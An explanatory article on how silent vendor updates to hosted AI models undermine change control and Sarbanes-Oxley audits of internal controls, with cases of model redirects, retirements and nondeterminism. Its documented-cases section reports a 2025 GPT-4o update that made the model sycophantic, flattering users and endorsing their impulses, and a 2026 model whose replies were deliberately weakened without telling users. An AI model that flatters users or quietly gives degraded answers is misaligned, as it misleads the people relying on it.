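# Change control for AI models that vendors update silently inside regulated business processes

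## What is change control, and what is a silently updated model?

Change control is the set of procedures an organisation uses to decide on, test, approve and record changes to a system it depends on. In corporate accounting, these systems are mostly software, such as the ledger, the program that pays suppliers, and the reports that managers review at month end. Auditors of these systems rely heavily on change control because they assume that software stays the same until someone requests, tests, approves and records a change.

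Companies now also run parts of their accounting on AI models that a vendor operates on its own servers. The vendor can change such a model without touching the customer's systems. If the customer doesn't learn of the change in time to test the changed model, the change is a silent update. Silent updates are awkward for auditors, for reasons that involve the law, how software controls work, and how a company's software uses a model it doesn't possess.

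### Why listed companies must assess their controls

In the early 2000s, a series of corporate and accounting scandals in the United States led to restated accounts, bankruptcies and losses for shareholders. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, two sections of which are relevant here.

Section 302, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify every annual and quarterly report. They certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses. They must also state whether the controls, or "other factors that could significantly affect internal controls", changed significantly after the evaluation. An officer can disclose such a change only if someone in the company knows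 about it.

Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) as of the end of each financial year and publish the result. Section 404(b) requires the accounting firm that audits the company's financial statements to report on that assessment. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the current rules on which companies need the auditor's report. Broadly, companies need it once their public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) reaches $75 million. Companies with under $100 million in revenue are exempt unless their float reaches $700 million, and most newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years.

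Under the proposal, only companies with a float of at least $2 billion and at least 60 months of public reporting would still need the auditor's report. Umesh (2026), in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, put the number of newly exempt companies at around 1,700. The SEC had not adopted the change by early December 2026. Management's own assessment would remain, so an exempt company would still have to satisfy itself about its software, but with one fewer outside check. The SEC acknowledges that an auditor's report can reveal a serious weakness that management missed or underrated.

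### Controls that people perform and controls that software performs

At its simplest, an internal control is a procedure that gives a company reasonable confidence that people follow its policies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US-listed companies. Its guide, *A Layperson’s Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting (ICFR)*, sorts these procedures by whether they affect operations, legal compliance or financial reporting. Section 404 covers only those that affect financial reporting.

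Auditors examine these controls under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a 2007 standard. It defines ICFR as a process that the top executives design or supervise, and that the board, managers and staff carry out, to provide reasonable assurance that the company's financial statements are reliable. Because the assurance only has to be reasonable, a single control can fail occasionally and still count as effective.

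People carry out many controls, such as when a manager signs off every payment above a limit or a clerk compares the bank statement with the ledger. Others are automated application controls, which are checks or calculations that software performs on transactions without a person. For example, a payment program may refuse to pay an invoice unless it matches the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived.

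Auditors like automated controls because a program that handles one invoice correctly will handle the next thousand like it in the same way, whereas a clerk may make mistakes when tired. The PCAOB observes that fully automated controls are "generally not subject to breakdowns due to human failure", and it expects them to carry less risk than manual ones, provided the controls around the software also work.

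Those surrounding controls are the IT general controls, or ITGCs. The PCAOB names three areas: changes to programs, access to programs, and computer operations (running the system reliably from day to day). *Beyond Technical Compliance*, a guide from the American advisory firm Schneider Downs, explains that ITGCs provide the reason to trust the systems that catch errors in the accounts, but don't catch those errors themselves. A failure in one ITGC can therefore undermine many application controls that have nothing visibly wrong with them.

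A program can start giving different results even when nobody has changed its code, because it may depend on outside data. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If someone changes the table, the program calculates different interest.

### One ordinary change, step by step

Suppose a company records equipment costing more than $5,000 as an asset and spreads the cost over several years. It charges cheaper equipment to the current year's expenses. Its invoice software applies the limit automatically. The finance director decides to raise the limit to $10,000. An orderly change goes roughly as follows, though practice varies in the details.

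1. Request. Someone in finance opens a ticket that describes the change, the reason for it and the control it affects.
2. Test. A developer edits a copy of the program, away from the live system. Finance staff run invoices through the copy, including awkward ones at exactly $5,000 and exactly $10,000, and compare the results with the answers they worked out beforehand.
3. Approval. A manager with authority over the process, who did not write the code, looks at the test results and signs.
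4. Release. A different person from the developer moves the approved version into the live system (programmers call this "production").
5. Record. The ticket keeps the names, dates, test results and version number, and the live system logs the release on its own.

Step 4 separates development from release because a developer who could do both could change the program after the manager approved it, and the approved version would never run. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024) traces many material weaknesses (the most serious grade of control failure) in change management to a lack of this separation. It adds that tools that give developers more freedom to release their own work have made such failures more common.

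At year end the auditor asks for a list of every release into the live system, picks a sample, and looks for the ticket behind each one. Starting from the tickets instead would miss any change that lacked one. If the list is complete and shows no release for the invoice program, the auditor has good grounds to think that the program running in December is the one that ran in January, and in some conditions may carry forward an earlier test of it. Schneider Downs notes that gaps in change management make it hard for the company to show that a control's logic stayed consistent through the year. The auditor may then stop relying on the control and do more checking by hand, often late in the audit cycle.

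### How auditors grade a failure

The PCAOB sorts failures into three grades, and they recur whenever anyone asks how much a changed model matters.

A control is deficient when its design or operation does not allow staff to prevent or detect misstatements on a timely basis in the normal course of their work. A deficiency in design means that a necessary control is missing or would fail even if everyone followed it. A deficiency in operation means that a well-designed control is not carried out properly. In the equipment example, the lack of an approval step would be a deficiency in design, while the developer skipping an existing step in August would be a deficiency in operation.

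A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. The definition leaves a good deal to judgement.

A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the annual or interim accounts will not be prevented or detected. A misstatement is material, roughly, if it is large enough to matter to an investor. A company with even one material weakness cannot call its ICFR effective.

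A control deficiency's grade depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood as a percentage. Whether a misstatement actually happened doesn't settle the grade, so a company can't clear itself by showing that its accounts were correct. The potential size depends partly on how much money passes through the faulty control. A later control can lower the grade if it is precise enough to catch a material error. Several small deficiencies affecting the same account can add up to a material weakness.

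### A model on someone else's computer

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using billions of numerical values (its weights) that its developer set by training it on large amounts of writing. Most companies that use a leading model reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to send requests to another over the internet. A model used this way is called a hosted model, because the vendor runs it on its own servers. To have the model classify an invoice, the customer's software sends the model identifier (the name of the model it wants), a prompt (written instructions, such as "choose one account from this list and return its number"), the text of the invoice, and a few settings, such as the maximum length of the reply. The model returns a reply, perhaps only an account number, and the customer's software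 posts the invoice to that account. The customer has no copy of the model, so it has no file whose date or version it could inspect. It has only the model's name, and the vendor can change several layers of the system behind that name, including the weights.

### Who makes the change

Changes to a process like this fall into three kinds, according to who makes them and who knows.

Some changes come from the customer. An accountant adds a line to the prompt because the company has opened a new ledger account, or an engineer adjusts a setting or switches to a newer model. The company's own staff make these changes, so the five steps apply just as they did to the $5,000 limit. The likely mistake is editing a prompt without a ticket, which staff may not think to open because a prompt looks like an email rather than a program. Ordinary change control can deal with this familiar problem.

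Vendors announce some model changes in advance, giving the date when they will retire a model or point its name at a newer one. The customer can then open a ticket, run past invoices through the replacement, and approve it or look for something else. The customer has less control than it would over packaged software on its own machines, where it would normally choose the installation date, but it has time to test the change.

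Some changes come from the vendor without notice. The vendor may consider an adjustment too small to mention, or may fix a fault or speed up its servers without realizing that this will change the answers customers get. The customer has no ticket for the change because nobody there knew about it.

An update is silent if it changes the model's behaviour and the customer neither made the change nor heard of it in time to test. An update announced on the morning of the switch is therefore still silent. An unannounced repair doesn't count as a silent update if it leaves every answer as it was. A hosted model can also assign the same invoice to two different accounts a minute apart when nobody has altered anything. This is run-to-run variation, not an update, but a clerk looking at a single odd result can't tell the two apart.

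### Five hundred invoices a day

A hypothetical listed company is large enough to need the auditor's report on its controls. Every working day it receives 500 supplier invoices averaging $2,000, worth $1 million in total, and a hosted model assigns each one to a ledger account. Over 250 working days, that comes to 125,000 invoices worth $250 million.

The choice of account affects reported profit. A $2,000 bill for repairing a pump is an expense of the current year, but a $2,000 bill for installing a new machine is part of the machine's cost and reduces profit gradually over the years the machine is in use. If the share of wrongly coded invoices rises by one percentage point, five more invoices worth $10,000 go to the wrong account each day, or $2.5 million over a full year. Some of those errors would offset one another, but errors caused by a single shift in a model's behaviour may well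 all distort profit in the same direction.

Since software makes the assignment and no person does, the coding step works as an automated application control. (An auditor might prefer to call it processing, and look for the control in whoever reviews the results. If nobody reviews most of the invoices, the label makes little practical difference.)

The company changes nothing on its side during the year, so the code, prompt, settings and model identifier in December are the ones it tested in January. Its ITGCs work, and only the right people have access. The list of releases it gives the auditor is complete and has no entries for the invoice process. For the program with the $5,000 limit, this would be almost enough to show that the control still works as it did when tested.

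Change control covers only the part of the process that the company runs. Suppose the vendor altered something in June, and from the next morning the model began recording annual software subscriptions as immediate expenses instead of prepayments. This resembles an interest calculation whose program stays the same while its table of rates changes. But a company owns its rate table and can lock it and log every edit, whereas the vendor owns the model. The company's change log would be accurate but empty, so the officers signing the section 302 certificate would in good faith report no significant change, even though the control may have changed in June.

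## What can change behind a model's name, and does pinning stop it?

Pinning a model prevents the biggest kind of change, a new set of weights, until a retirement date that the vendor sets. Before then, the vendor can still change the other things that affect the model's answers. The invoice company could have pinned its model in January and still found its software subscriptions coded differently in June.

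### The layers behind the name

A vendor's servers answer each request using many parts, which together make up the serving configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the parts that vendors change on their own schedules while the public name stays the same. The paper notes that most of these changes are routine maintenance, safety work or capacity management, with no intent to deceive. The customer has to judge any such change from the model's replies.

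The weights are the model itself. New weights can change how it handles whole categories of invoices at once, and they often change the wording and length of its replies.

Vendors can also place their own text, called a system prompt, ahead of the customer's prompt. Suppose a vendor adds a line asking the model to briefly explain its answers. A reply that used to read "6140" becomes a sentence with 6140 in it, and accounting software that accepts only four digits rejects it. That failure is easy to see, but the effect of a line telling the model to be more cautious would be harder to spot, because the model might start sending more invoices to a general "other expenses" account.

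Safety filters are separate programs that check requests and replies for misuse. If a vendor tightened one, an invoice from a pesticide maker might start returning a refusal instead of an account number. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes one such safety layer, monitoring that can stop a conversation for review, which OpenAI added when it released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. Clerks would probably notice a stricter filter quickly because the refused invoices would pile up in a queue.

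Some vendors also offer retrieval, which means searching a store of documents and adding the best matches to the prompt. A company might upload its accounting manual so that the model can use the rule on prepayments. If the vendor changes how the search ranks passages, the model may receive the paragraph on equipment instead and give a fluent but wrong answer. A company that runs its own search avoids this problem.

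Sampling settings govern how the model picks its words. Before choosing each token, which is a word or part of one, the model scores every possible option. The best-known setting, temperature, controls how often the software picks lower-scoring tokens. At zero it always takes the highest-scoring one, and at higher values it picks others more often. A change in the vendor's default would make repeated runs of the same invoice either more or less consistent. Customers could once set the temperature themselves, but vendors are withdrawing that option. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature, Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 returns an error for any request that includes it.

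A vendor can save memory and time by storing a model's weights with fewer digits, which engineers call quantization. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on the blog of the AI company Morph, says that copies of one model stored at different precision give different outputs. If the model assigns invoices to accounts, most invoices would go to the same account as before. The changes would cluster among invoices that were already hard to classify, so errors could increase without any pattern that a clerk would recognise.

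The serving software turns text and images into numbers, runs the model and turns the result back into text. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. A company submitting scanned invoices might have seen fewer misread amounts after the fix. Although this was an improvement, results from a test on 24 September no longer applied to the system running on 26 September.

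A vendor may run the same model on several kinds of chip, whose arithmetic can differ in the last digits. Few customers would notice the difference on any single invoice.

Routing decides which combination of these parts handles a request. Under routing, Ristea and Mavroudis include staged rollouts, experiments that give different customers different versions, and configurations that depend on region or type of customer account. A company's Ohio and Dublin offices might have the same invoice assigned to different ledger accounts on the same afternoon. Routing also makes testing less reliable, since a company's test requests may reach a different configuration from its live ones.

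### Why identical requests get different answers

Hosted models often give different replies to the same request at temperature zero, although a fixed model should give the same reply every time because its choice of words isn't random at that setting. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It got 80 different replies, according to *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) on the engineering blog TianPan.co.

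The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010.

A model adds many numbers to produce each token, and the order of the additions slightly affects how the result is rounded. That order depends on the size of the batch, because vendors process several customers' requests together to use their chips efficiently. Batch size in turn depends on how many other requests are arriving at that moment. The rounding differences are tiny, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, they can reverse the ranking, and the model then builds the rest of its reply on a different token.

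Engineers had often blamed the problem on processors working in parallel and finishing in an unpredictable order. The lab rejected that explanation because a typical run of a language model contains no addition whose result depends on which processor finishes first. Willison (2025), a programmer who quotes the lab's argument on his blog, found it convincing. The lab also argued that the problem would arise on any kind of chip, since server load varies everywhere.

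In a further test, the lab rewrote three core operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph reports that all 1,000 replies then matched exactly, which supports the lab's explanation. The lab's version ran 61.5% slower, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with SGLang, its open-source serving software. A company running its own model could accept that slowdown, but a customer of a hosted model has to take whatever the vendor runs. I'd guess few vendors want to give up a third of their speed so that auditors can repeat a test.

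For the invoice company, this run-to-run variation should affect mostly borderline invoices. The model might code a particular pump invoice as a repair 95 times in 100 and as equipment the other five. An update might change that split to 70 and 30, but single replies would look the same as before, so methods for detecting changed answers compare sets of replies.

### Aliases and snapshots

An alias is a model identifier that the vendor may point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for live business use. Google moved gemini-flash-latest to a preview model in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Customers who call an alias send the same request before and after the change.

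A dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is an identifier that the vendor intends to keep pointing to one version. Pinning means calling the snapshot instead of the alias.

You can't reliably tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with that generation. As recently as October 2025, Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release. At OpenAI, gpt-5.6 looks like a version number but is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol. The customer has to check the vendor's documentation for each name, and ideally record the result alongside the January test.

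### What a snapshot fixes

Anthropic is the most explicit vendor about what can change behind a model's name. Its *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company not to update the weights or configuration of an existing model identifier. The request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can still change, and these updates occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior". A customer who sees unexpected differences should suspect an infrastructure update first.

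That admission is useful, but the vendor judges what is "minor" without knowing what the customer does with the answers. At the invoice company, even one extra miscoded invoice in a hundred adds up to millions of dollars over a year.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's and other developers' models through its Azure cloud, goes further by promising fixed weights and a fixed API once a model is generally available (ready for business use). It also says that security patches to the software running the model don't affect outputs. I'm not sure how a customer could check this, because outputs vary from run to run.

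Ristea and Mavroudis note that OpenAI documents its dated snapshots as immutable. In September 2025, Google's *Gemini models* said only that stable models "usually don't change" and warned that Google could swap experimental models without notice.

### What happens when the vendor retires a snapshot

Vendors retire models to free computing capacity for new ones. They publish their retirement terms, for example on OpenAI's and Google Cloud's lifecycle pages, in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and in AWS's *Model lifecycle*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, hosts models from several developers on its Bedrock service.

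| Service | Terms as of | Notice before retirement | Calls after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | November 2026 | At least 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised and image models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic API | December 2026 | At least 60 days | Requests fail (404 error) |
| Google Gemini API | December 2026 | Varies by model; 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Some requests go to a newer model, others fail |
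| Google Cloud | May 2026 | Date announced after a newer stable model appears; closed to new users a month before | Requests typically fail (404 error) |
| Microsoft Azure | May 2026 | At least 60 days, with a standard life of 18 months | Requests fail (410 error) or go to a newer model, depending on the deployment |
| Amazon Bedrock | Models launched from 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | For models launched earlier, requests fail |

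The last column matters most for change control. If requests fail, invoice processing stops and somebody investigates, but if the vendor redirects them, processing continues on a model that nobody at the company has tested.

Google has started redirecting requests for some retired models to newer ones. In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* still defined a shut-down model as "completely turned off". On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, and requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. Both retired models were generally available, 3.7 Flash for only eight weeks. That day's release note listed both the deprecation and the switch. Unless Google also warned customers some other way, these were silent updates even for companies that had followed the advice to avoid "latest" aliases.

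The next switch came with more warning but was a larger change. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes vendors' announcements, carries Google's notice of 2 November 2026. From 1 December, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for 2.5 Flash go to 3.5 Flash-Lite, at the new models' prices. Google had written on 18 September that the 2.5 models "will continue to be served until further notice". A company whose financial year ends on 31 December had 29 days to test the replacement before it began coding the year's final month of invoices. Some customers' requests may fail outright because the newer models reject certain older settings, but this is arguably better for them than a change of model they don't notice.

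Gemini 4 Argon, released for general use on 13 October, will follow on 15 December with two weeks' notice. Google had earlier redirected a dated preview as well, as a reply in the developer-forum thread *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirms. Other Google previews stop working instead of being redirected. Rinkesh reported 404 errors in a live system in *Production pipeline broken after Gemini 3 Flash Preview stopped working*.

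Azure customers can choose what happens. For standard deployments (a deployment is the customer's own running copy of a model), Microsoft offers three settings:

- move to each new default version, with at least two weeks' notice
- move only when the current version retires
- never move, in which case the deployment stops working at retirement

Customers who reserve dedicated capacity always have to migrate by hand. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o snapshots on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1, a different generation of model. GPT-5.1 wasn't available as a standard deployment before that date, so customers could test it only through another deployment type. The third setting looks best for a financial control, provided somebody tracks the retirement dates.

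The same snapshot can retire on different days on different platforms. Azure retired gpt-4o-2024-08-06 from standard deployments that March, while OpenAI's API will keep it until 14 January 2027. Anthropic warns that Amazon and Google set their own schedules for the Claude models they operate. For older Bedrock models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* tells customers to update their code before the end date because AWS won't migrate them automatically.

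Vendors can also change the notice periods, or depart from them. OpenAI gave GPT-5 customers six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would retire its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027, three months later. OpenAI allows itself to give shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in its notice. By late October, someone had complained on OpenAI's developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

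In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice before a model's retirement, with a footnote. It now promises 60 days, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 61, from 30 September to 30 November 2026. Sixty days is shorter than a financial quarter, so a company could receive notice and lose the model between one quarterly certification and the next. Anthropic partly makes up for this by listing an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2.

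### A name that would settle the question

Ristea and Mavroudis use the term referential stability for the property a name needs before anyone can rely on it in this way. An identifier has this property if everyone who looks it up by a given method, anywhere in a given context (a period, a region, a group of customers), reaches the same configuration.

Ordinary software can often be identified by a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Two people whose files have the same hash can be confident that the files are identical. Other references are stable only because somebody keeps a promise, as the registry that maintains permanent identifiers for academic papers does. A vendor's model snapshot also depends on a promise, which covers mainly the weights.

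Whether a model name is stable depends on where and for how long it is used. A name might be stable for one office over one week but unstable across five countries over a year. The invoice company needs it to be stable for the whole financial year and in every place from which it sends invoices. Otherwise, the January test may still be true of the configuration that answered in January, but nobody can tell whether that configuration answered in December. A stable name would establish which configuration the test covered, but not whether the test was good.

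OpenAI's API seemed to offer a way to detect such changes. Each reply included a field called system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI said identified the configuration behind the reply. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that something in the underlying system had changed.

Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model identifiers. They sent the same prompt in groups of 100 requests from one account and one internet address, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed (a number that makes any random choices repeatable). Because only the time varied on their side, they attribute differences in the code to OpenAI's side.

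| Identifier | Kind | Distinct codes | Share of the commonest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 codes over the two months. It would have returned only one if its name fixed the configuration and the code identified that configuration. Two of its replies drawn at random would carry the same code less than 19% of the time, because the chance of a match can't exceed the share of the most common code. Pinning made little difference for GPT-4o, where the alias returned 137 codes and the snapshot it pointed to returned 129. They shared 121 codes, which fits OpenAI's statement that the alias led to that snapshot.

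The researchers conclude that the field can't serve as a stable reference, and I think their counts support that. They also say the configuration drifts continuously, but whether that's right depends on how much of the configuration the code tracks. OpenAI has never published exactly what goes into the code. Two different codes might mark two groups of servers, or two builds of the same software, that give identical answers to every invoice. Ristea and Mavroudis counted codes and did not compare replies, so their data can't show that any answer changed. An unchanged code wouldn't have proved that the answers stayed the same, either.

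An alarm for new codes in the field would have been useless in practice, because for gpt-4.1 it would have gone off more than three times a day on average. OpenAI has since deprecated the field, and its newer Responses API omits it.

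## What happened in documented cases?

The changing fingerprint codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected do not show whether any customer got a different answer, but in several public cases customers clearly did. Sometimes the vendor changed the model's behaviour on purpose, sometimes it sent requests for one model to another, and sometimes its servers malfunctioned. What a customer could do about it depended largely on the cause.

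### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known evidence concerns GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of each model. They used eight tasks, from number puzzles to a medical licensing exam, and a temperature of 0.1 to keep run-to-run variation low.

One task was to reason step by step and then say whether a number was prime. The test set had 500 prime and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only an answer. That answer was nearly always "composite", which was correct for half of the test set. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same period.

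In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to call either model better or worse in general, while headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* added 500 composite numbers to the test, because the draft it reviewed had used only primes. It found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", the June version almost always guessed "composite", and neither did the arithmetic. It interpreted this as a sign that OpenAI's fine-tuning (extra training that shapes how a model uses its abilities) had changed GPT-4's default guess without removing any ability.

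The 84% figure, which includes composites, seems to contradict them, probably because the tests used different numbers. The critics left out composites with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, whereas Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, and most random composites have a small factor. The March version could identify 16,450 as even, for example. So it probably did some real checking on easy numbers, which the June version had stopped doing, but neither version could reliably test hard ones.

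The result on computer code needs a similar correction. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 easy exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and submitted the replies unedited to its automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March and 10% in June. The June version had started wrapping its code in formatting marks, which look tidy in a chat window but aren't valid Python. With the marks removed, the June version passed 70%, compared with 52% for the March version.

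In one test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It followed the required format 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June, mainly because the June version capitalised the first letter. A clerk might not notice the capital, but a company's software looking for an exact match would reject nearly every reply.

The most useful result for the invoice company comes from the medical exam, where GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. If the company's model changed as much, about 61 of its 500 daily invoices would go to a different account, while the error rate would rise by only about four points. Run-to-run variation can't explain changes this large. On an opinion survey, GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June versions, but two runs of the same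 version disagreed only 2.8% of the time for March and 7.0% for June.

The two versions had separate dated identifiers, and customers could call both. The study therefore measured how much the model changed from one snapshot to the next, and a customer who had pinned the March version could compare the two before switching. The critics, who thought the alarm was exaggerated, agreed that such changes can break products built on an API. They added that OpenAI kept snapshots for only a few months, so pinning only postponed the problem.

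### Updates the vendor intended

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model's name stayed the same, and OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle.

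OpenAI tested its April 2025 GPT-4o update before release, and both the automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. In change-control terms, the update went through testing and approval, and the approvers overrode the one warning because no measurement supported it.

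Users complained within days. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, so whether API customers got the flattering version must be inferred from the model identifiers. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) notes that the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. Customers who called it almost certainly received the update and then the rollback. Neither account suggests that GPT-4o's dated snapshots changed. OpenAI also offered developers the GPT-4.1 models as a more stable option.

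An overly agreeable model reviewing a manager's explanation for an unexpected jump in costs might accept a poor one, though flattery would hardly affect an account number.

A year later, Anthropic altered Claude Code, its programming tool, three times in six weeks. The changes also reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that other companies use to build their own agents. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the details:

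- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen.
- On 26 March, it tried to save computing costs by discarding old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. A bug discarded it at every later step too, and the model became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added a system prompt line limiting final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but one of a broader set of tests, run later, showed a 3% drop.

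The models kept their names throughout. Anthropic explained the March reduction in a dialog box inside the program, so companies running unattended processes might not have seen it. Users began reporting worse results in early March, but Anthropic at first couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Customers could raise the reasoning level themselves but had to wait for a fix for the other two changes. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a company calling the models directly would have seen no difference, but one that had built its invoice process on the Agent SDK might have.

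Another intended change came with a new model rather than an update. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models. Willison (2026) quotes the passage about this from the system card, a 319-page document that describes the model and its safeguards. Users would get a reply as usual, without being told that it was deliberately weaker.

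Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Willison recorded the reversal on 11 June. The limits were never aimed at accounting customers, but a company can't assume that a vendor who restricts a model will always return a refusal or an error that the company's software could count.

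### Requests sent to a different model

In May 2025, Google began sending requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a newer model, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06. Customers in the developer-forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* said they had no warning. They noticed quickly because applications broke. One developer's requests began failing on the day of the change with an error about reply length. Another said requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes.

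A customer who had requested the March model posted a response whose model_version field named the May model, revealing the switch. The response used 17,112 tokens in total, including 8,920 for the prompt. The remaining 8,192 exactly matched the customer's output limit, and the customer concluded that the new model's internal reasoning had used it up.

One participant in the thread wrote that the new version was turning away rape victims, which was the worst consequence anyone reported there.

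Google replied formally after eight days. It did not restore the March model to the Gemini API, but a user in another thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, said the model was still available through Vertex, Google Cloud's AI platform. Customers could therefore move to Vertex or adapt to the new model.

Several developers thought the complaint unreasonable. Google's documentation said that preview models could change or disappear without notice, and nobody should run a live business process on one. The original poster accepted the general warning but argued that a date in a model's name is a promise of a fixed version, since there would be no other reason to include one. The sceptics have the better case on the terms as written, and a company could keep previews out of its financial controls. That rule would no longer be enough, because Google's redirects in October 2026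 moved customers off generally available models.

The thread also says that the team behind Aider, a coding tool with a widely cited benchmark, published a cost figure for the March model and then found it was wrong. They couldn't rerun the test to correct it, because the name now led to a different model. An auditor, or anyone else, repeating the invoice company's January test in December could have the same problem.

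Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* announced that the "-latest" alias would move to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 6 March 2026 and that the old preview would shut down on 9 March. A customer pointed out that Google had announced the deprecation on 26 February, 11 days before the shutdown, although its documentation promised at least two weeks. Alias users had only eight days before the switch. One customer reported getting only "unavailable" errors from the new model for days. Although Google had announced the update, it was effectively silent for a customer who couldn't reach the new model to test it.

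Vendors often change the model behind some other API identifiers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) traced deepseek-chat, an identifier from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek recorded them in its public release notes, so customers who read the notes could keep up with the changes.

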